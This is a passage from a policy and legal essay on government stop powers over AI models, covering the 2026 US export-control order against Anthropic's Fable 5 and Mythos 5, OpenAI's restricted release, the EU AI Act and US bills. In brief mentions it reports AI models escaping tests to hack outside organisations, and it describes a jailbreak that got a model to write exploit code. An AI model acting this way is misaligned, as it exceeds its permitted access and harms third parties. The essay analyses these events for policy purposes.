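| Appeal | Not needed | Courts, which left the main question open | None in the policy | Judicial review |

The British order did less damage to open science than a publication ban would have, because other researchers could still read and criticise the university's earlier papers on the sensors. It also withheld something of value, because a company with only the papers would still have to design and manufacture its own chip, without the university's help or permission. The government knew who the buyer was, even if it told the public very little about the company.

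The Dutch government had no particular buyer to assess, because anyone, whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, could read the methods once *Science* published the paper. Officials therefore had to weigh the paper's value to everyone against the chance that somebody would misuse it, and an export office has no special skill in making that judgement.

A similar order could work for AI if the developer had not already posted the weights. For example, blocking a licence for a trained navigation model could slow a buyer that had the paper but lacked the data or expertise to rebuild the model.

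Export licensing can cover more transfers than the British law, which applies only to acquisitions. US officials have since applied export controls to AI models. But the Dutch licence requirement applied only to researchers in the Netherlands, and Kawaoka could publish without a licence.

Both governments were protecting national security, a narrower purpose than the one Sahoo and colleagues want a veto to serve. The Act covers British buyers, and investors linked to the UK were involved in five of last year's nine final orders. But like export controls, the Act probably wouldn't stop a sale to the government's own army.

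## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law, as the Dutch had with Fouchier's paper, to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Both AI models were already in use, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

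### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a phone call on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials while discussing something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day,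 adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

On Friday 12 June, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Accounts differ on how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic. Company sources said that a call at 1 p.m., without prior warning, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

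The letter applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world "until further notice", according to News Times (2026). Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and that it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The letter did not explain what was wrong with Fable 5.

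The models came back in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the order for Mythos 5 only (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 returned first although it had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would receive it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

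Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

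### A private letter with the force of law

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules and a public list of items. But it can privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

Officials had used such letters before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this order as unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national.

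Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions the letter relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second, in the department's regulations, allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The Pentagon's earlier supply-chain designation of Anthropic was a separate dispute under a different law.

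The second provision is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about Chinese or Russian intelligence. But Canadian programmers and British hospitals also needed a licence, and the letter did not connect them to any foreign spy agency.

The order affected Anthropic's own staff through the rule on deemed exports. If Fable 5's weights are controlled technology, the law treats a French engineer opening them in San Francisco as an export to France, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff came two weeks later and did not mention Fable 5.

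### Whether using a model exports it

Most users receive only Fable 5's answers, not the model itself. Export law covers this exchange only if someone has sent something controlled out of the country or released it to a foreigner. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, because giving them to a foreign national looks like a transfer of technology. But a control on weights would affect the foreign staff who handle them and hardly any customers.

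It is harder to tell whether the export rules cover the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and a model's answer could include instructions for a controlled hacking tool. The answer would clearly be released, because the user receives it. But the letter required a licence for the models by name and did not mention individual answers or identify the controlled items they might help someone build. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the government would be restricting access to answers that did not yet exist.

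The order stopped access to the models, and the department's past positions count against treating that access as an export. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control as long as no technology or source code was transferred. All three were still on the department's website when Lutnick sent the letter. In a 2016 rule, the department also explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

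Harvard Law Review compares using Fable 5 to receiving object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. A Fable 5 user receives even less, since the model stays on the server.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can carry much of a model's ability abroad, selling access resembles a slow transfer. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument fails for the same reason as the one about object code, because the possibility of laborious extraction does not legally count as a release.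 The reply is more persuasive for a laboratory that collects answers on an industrial scale than for a lawyer who asks a few questions. Even then, it would justify limits on bulk use or on particular laboratories rather than a ban on all foreigners.

In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department didn't already have this power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that already exists.

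Lawyers disagree about how legally weak the order was. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, found its legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The two views are compatible if Rozenshtein was judging the order as it applied to the weights and Bullock as it applied to the public, whom it affected most.

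No court appears to have settled how far the government's power to issue such orders extends. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product around Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government needs clear authority from Congress to use so large a power. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge might decide there is no longer a live dispute, as the Amsterdam appeal court did over Fouchier's licence. Anthropic had obeyed the order and negotiated, which got its models back online but did not test the government's power in court.

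### The case for stopping first

Officials had about a day between Jassy's call and the letter. The report they had came from a company that stood to lose money if Fable 5 failed, and it concerned a kind of model that the developer had been calling dangerous since April. The officials could not know how many other people had found the same jailbreak.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised the administration, said that Amodei had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted reluctantly (Fortune (2026)). He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the order (Lawrence (2026)). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause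 access.

A stop order also does less lasting damage to a hosted model than to most research, because the developer can switch the model back on. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day offline costs Anthropic and its customers $20 million, and that a serious jailbreak would cause $400 million of damage for each day the model stayed up. An official should then order a stop if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 5%. On a Friday evening, with one alarming report and no time to test it, an official might reasonably put that chance at 10%, which would justify the order.

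But if testing over the weekend cuts the estimate to 1%, the expected damage falls to $4 million a day, well below the cost of the stop, and the model should return on Monday. The result also depends on what attackers could do without the model. If three-quarters of the damage would happen anyway through other models, the stop prevents only $100 million a day, and the official needs to be at least 20% sure. The need for speed can therefore justify a weekend offline on thin evidence, but an 18-day stop needs stronger evidence as it continues.

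### What the Amazon report contained

The government has not published its evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, though it had read a report it believed was behind the order. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known.

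Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, because defenders need AI models to answer these questions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

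This evidence suggests that the jailbreak added almost no risk, but it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back online. Matching the examples in one report shows only that those examples were easy, and the same method might still have worked on harder code, where models of this class have their real advantage. Anthropic says the method exposed no advantage of that kind, and nobody in government has published a test that contradicts this.

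The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for security risks, examined both the original and the improved safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that its secretary considered inadequate.

It isn't clear what would have satisfied him. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build these, and Anthropic had said so at the launch. If every model fails the standard, a veto holder can stop any developer it likes and always have a reason. Anthropic warned that applying the standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases.

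### Security or punishment

Many people suspected political capture, with the administration using a security power to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its limits on military use. The previous October, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Two days after the letter, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune (2026)). No other developer is known to have received such a letter, although GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon report described.

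There is also evidence of a genuine security concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, denied any links to China.

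An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. Epoch AI offers some support for this, having found that Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on harder exploitation tests. That difference explains why officials might watch Anthropic's models more closely, but not why they should take them offline over a jailbreak that revealed only ordinary abilities.

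The government's later conduct suggests it wasn't trying to ruin Anthropic. It restored both models within three weeks, although a longer ban could have wrecked Anthropic's planned sale of shares. While the ban was still in force, it also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit.

Hegseth's post shows that a cabinet member enjoyed Anthropic's trouble, but Hegseth did not sign the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Judge Lin found that the government's earlier measures had punished Anthropic for its criticism, which makes it more reasonable to suspect retaliation in June, but that ruling concerned a different decision. No public document shows that Lutnick or Bessent acted out of revenge. The most likely explanation is probably that officials were sincerely worried, and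 were quick to believe the worst of Anthropic because they already distrusted it.

Companies might also have captured the process. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic and argues that the outcome depended on which chief executive had which secretary's phone number. Amazon's interests were mixed, since it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Jassy raised concerns about the whole industry, and there is no evidence that he asked for export controls. Amazon had unusual access to the government, which held the veto, but on the available evidence did not control it. But a rival that wanted to hurt Anthropic could have made the same call, and the government had no set procedure for checking the claim before it acted.

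The way the order ended could also help officials win concessions from Anthropic on unrelated matters, such as military contracts, without sending another letter. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and ensure "alignment across the U.S. Government", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The statement did not define alignment. Bove notes that a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to appease a government that can turn off its products. Officials don't seem to have won concessions on military contracts, since Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court in October.

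### A process that could be checked

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Such a law would bind rivals that take less care, which could help Anthropic commercially but is also the main public argument for a binding rule.

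Congress had trouble finding out how the June decision was made. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether rival models had faced the same tests, when officials first raised their concerns, and who could restore access and on what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

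Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes an independent agency with power to issue emergency orders. The agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then impose a temporary remedy. The table compares this plan with what happened in June.

| | June order | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | None published | A finding that independent testers have confirmed |
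| Reasons | A private letter without technical details | Written findings within 30 days, with an unclassified version |
| Duration | Until further notice | Lapses if the agency misses a deadline |
| Remedy | A licence for every foreign user | From a software fix to a suspension, depending on the danger |
| Court review | Possible, but on untested law | Written into the statute |

Testing rival models would have done the most to settle the argument. If an independent team had tried the Amazon method on Fable 5 and its competitors over the first weekend, the results would have shown whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous and whether the government had a good reason to treat Anthropic differently. Officials could have shown any secret intelligence to a judge or to reviewers with security clearance.

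The order could also have been narrower. The Amazon report was about bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, so it had little bearing on Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to selected partners with fewer safeguards. Officials may have had other concerns about who those partners were, but they could have addressed them by removing one suspect organisation and letting the rest keep the model.

An agency would still be open to political influence. Rasser wants to build it around CAISI, which has about 30 staff and whose leaders the commerce secretary can dismiss at will. Unless Congress gave the agency secure funding and its leaders fixed terms, its findings would be little more independent than Lutnick's letter. The agency would also need access to models before release, because a 72-hour check works only if the testers already know the model well.

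### Who lost access

The order was meant to keep the models from foreign spies, but it also cut off American users. Anthropic had already blocked access from adversary countries, according to Axios. Its older models stayed online, so most customers could keep working with weaker ones.

Legion told the court that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada, so it might have needed a licence even if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). Legion called the harm existential, but it was seeking an injunction and so had a reason to describe the harm as severe. No court has tested the claim.

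Foreign organisations that used the models for defence also lost access. Axios reported that the shutdown had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the order shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A measure against unsafe AI therefore excluded one of the few public bodies able to look for further jailbreaks. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to other partners in the US and abroad, even though the law no longer required a licence.

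Some of the order's drawbacks outlasted it. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic passes those requests to a weaker model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If many start checking, foreign researchers in American laboratories could face new barriers even without another order.

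Critics also predicted that customers would move to Chinese models, which Washington can't switch off. This is plausible, but neither Rasser nor the security executives who made the argument said how many customers had left. There is also no public evidence that the order had benefits, such as preventing an attack.

### OpenAI's turn

The government soon intervened again, without using export law. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

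OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). It also said it did not prefer to release models this way. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the government had lifted the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

This procedure was better in some respects, because the testing came before general release and no customer lost a tool it already relied on. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a rival's best models, so refusing would have been risky. One person familiar with the events had told Axios in June that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", in which companies would not dare to defy the White House. An official said any model at the Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration.

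No other export-control letter about an AI model is on public record, but such letters are confidential, and a company that complied might never disclose one. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish the technical features that concern it, using a category of the control list reserved for new items. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and a company that had fallen out with the government could point to a rival with the same features.

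## Stop powers in statute: the EU AI Act and US bills

When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, no law specified what officials had to prove or how the company could object. The European Union has had such a law in force since August 2026, and the US Congress is considering several. They differ most in whether the government or the developer must act first and in how certain the danger must be.

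### How the Commission can take a model off the market

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Under *Article 93* in the Commission's online text of the Act, the Commission can request that a developer follow the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring a request of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

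The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls them the "first tool of choice". If they fail, *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger from the most capable models that could spread across the EU), *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model, but it must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

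*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the testers ask for the model's weights and for access to the servers that host it. They can also make the developer turn off its logging so that it can't see what they try. OpenAI's safety committee has no publicly known rights like these and takes the company's test results largely on trust.

Not all of these steps are compulsory. Before the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall, the most drastic measure, has no such condition. Read literally, it sets the vaguest test, requiring only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would still need good evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and the developer can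 sue.

The Commission can also issue an emergency order keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie" breach of the Act, meaning one that looks real at first sight. The implementing regulation sets no maximum length for such an order. A developer might argue that the Commission has given itself this power, because the two articles it cites as authority cover evaluations and the procedure for fines, and neither mentions emergency orders.

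Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. For other measures, *Article 94*, a page in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, points to the rights that EU product-safety law gives manufacturers. These include at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent.

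The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also annul an unlawful withdrawal order, but on complex technical questions EU judges usually check the Commission's reasoning rather than substitute their own view. A challenged measure stays in force unless the court suspends it, so a developer could win long after customers have moved to another model.

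### Research and armies

The Act exempts most research. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces two exemptions. One covers models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. The other covers any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission would therefore have no power under the Act to stop a university from developing camera-navigation software or a company from training a dangerous model.

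The Act also exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. A firm that sells drone software only to armies is outside the Act. If it also sells the software to farmers, the Act covers the product but not the army's use of it. An army can also buy a civilian system and modify it for combat without coming under the Act.

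The EU AI Act still covers a general-purpose model when an army is among its customers. The Commission could restrict Gemini in Europe for helping amateurs make biological weapons, but not for being supplied to the Pentagon. The power may therefore help against weapons that criminals build using a model, but it does very little about weapons that governments build. Drone guidance software would usually be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model anyway.

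The line between national security and ordinary policing is also unclear in practice, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, which argues that the exemption adds to legal uncertainty. A government that wanted to use a surveillance system without complying with the Act would have a reason to call the work national security.

Because of the exemptions, the Commission cannot reach most of what Sahoo and colleagues want a veto to prevent. The exemptions do have a sensible purpose. Member states never gave the EU control of their armed forces, and EU supervision of every experiment would burden thousands of harmless projects.

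### The first inquiries

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 9 October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first demands for information had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The demands covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

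OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's demands, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The inquiries concern the Hugging Face attack and a similar incident at Anthropic, in which a Claude model got online during a test and hacked three other organisations. The AI Office sent the demands after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough.

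Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which was as far as it had got in four months.

The research exemption may block the cases. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks. The exemption has an exception for real-world testing, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even though the models attacked real organisations. The Commission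 has a better argument if it can show that the companies were already using the models in their own business, because it could then say that the companies had put the models into service.

Even if the Commission won, keeping a model off the European market would not stop its developer from running it in private.

### A voluntary review in Washington

The United States has no comparable law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. National security agencies would use classified tests to decide which models qualified, and the government could share early access with trusted partners. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that the order created no licences, mandatory tests or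 government veto.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The executive order had given officials a way to learn about a dangerous model but no way to act, so they used a power that Congress had designed for something else. The 30-day review might have been more useful if it had included a narrow power to extend the wait.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for bigger companies (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

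The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026). The secretary could then issue an emergency order.

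A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of a model causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, lists penalties of up to $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order, and up to ten years in prison for doing so wilfully. A company couldn't treat a prison sentence as a business expense, as it might a one-off fine.

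The secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. This goes further than the EU's power. With this power, the secretary could have stopped the tests before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if an evaluator had realised in early July what OpenAI's agents were doing, which OpenAI's own staff did not.

The secretary would act first and the developer would go to court afterwards. Unless Congress wrote a special procedure, a judge would normally ask whether the secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, which is easier to show than that the model was dangerous. That is a lot of power for an official whom the president can dismiss, and whose office sent Anthropic the June letter.

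In return for the new federal rules, the bill would override state laws that set their own requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still protect consumers and children, according to BillTrack50.

### Anthropic's draft

In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model over any of four dangers, including automated AI research, with protection against political favouritism. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the company said the bill represented proposals it had been making since June.

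The draft's grounds for blocking a model are narrower than Amodei's. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Automated research is no longer a separate ground, although the draft deals with it elsewhere.

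Anthropic's draft bill guards against favouritism by requiring a judge's approval. To block anything, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If this had been the law in June, Lutnick would have had to show a judge the Amazon report before Fable 5 went offline, and on the public evidence he would probably have lost.

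Safety advocates strongly disliked the draft. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the judge must consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but is not told to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, since the case would be about it, but the wording does favour the developer.

Under the draft, evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This seems likely, because an evaluator that keeps finding problems may not get hired again. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, so a slow evaluator could withhold bad news without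 missing the deadline.

The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a company facing a similar suit could try to use such a clause in its defense. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

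Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after the government had targeted it. That may be true, but it doesn't make the draft wrong, since other developers have the same reason to fear an official with a grudge. The stronger criticism is that the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law each time the technology outgrew the old one.

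| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce secretary | Federal judge |
| What they must find | That the measure is necessary and appropriate, or for an emergency order, an apparent breach and an urgent risk | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from one of three sources |
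| Deadline | At least 21 days for the developer to answer before a fine | 72 hours for an evaluator to refer a danger | 72 hours for an evaluator to report one, after its assessment |
| Who goes to court | The developer, afterwards | The developer, afterwards | The government, beforehand |
| Unreleased models | Mostly exempt | Covered | Partly covered, through separate rules on containment and automated research |

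Neither American proposal is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Another House bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Any of these bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

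### One model under two tests

Suppose a company plans to release a model that, in tests, guides trained biologists through most steps of making a dangerous virus. The testers think a determined group could succeed with it but would still need a year or two in a laboratory.

The Commission could probably act under the EU AI Act, because the tests would give it a serious and substantiated concern. It could demand better safeguards and, if it judged it necessary, keep the model off the European market. The government would probably lose under Anthropic's draft. A biological weapon is on the draft's list and could kill far more than 50 people, but a judge would struggle to call an attack that is a year or two away "imminent". The FRONTIER Act also uses that word, though a commerce secretary might interpret it more broadly than a judge would.

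Suppose ten companies have models with similar test results, and only two of the models would ever lead to an attack, but nobody can tell which two. A regulator that acts on serious concern would hold back all ten, while a judge who insists on imminent harm would release them all. If holding back a harmless model costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, the regulator's approach costs $8 billion and is worth it only if each dangerous model would do more than $4 billion of damage. A model that helps someone make a virus that could start a pandemic would easily do that much damage, but one that helps with ordinary fraud probably wouldn't.

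If a company keeps a model on its own servers, a judge applying an imminence test can reasonably wait, because the company can still cut off access when the danger gets closer. But nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so a judge would have to stop it beforehand, when an attack is furthest away and imminence is hardest to show. Congress could fix this by requiring imminence for hosted models and only a substantial risk for open weights.

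### The First Amendment

The US Constitution also limits stop powers. Courts treat an order that forbids publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, as the most serious kind of interference with free speech. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, although the government said publication would harm national security.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case in which the government succeeded in stopping publication, though only temporarily. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had relied on public sources and interviews. The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner, and he considered a mistake that led to nuclear war worse than one that delayed an article. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which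 restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who develops it.

The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information and the government dropped the case. The appeal court never ruled, so the case shows that a judge may stop a paper about a weapon of mass destruction, but not that higher courts would agree. AI research has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, and a paper on camera navigation is far less dangerous than a design for a hydrogen bomb.

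In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The US government treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes and required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeal court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one, holding that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other.

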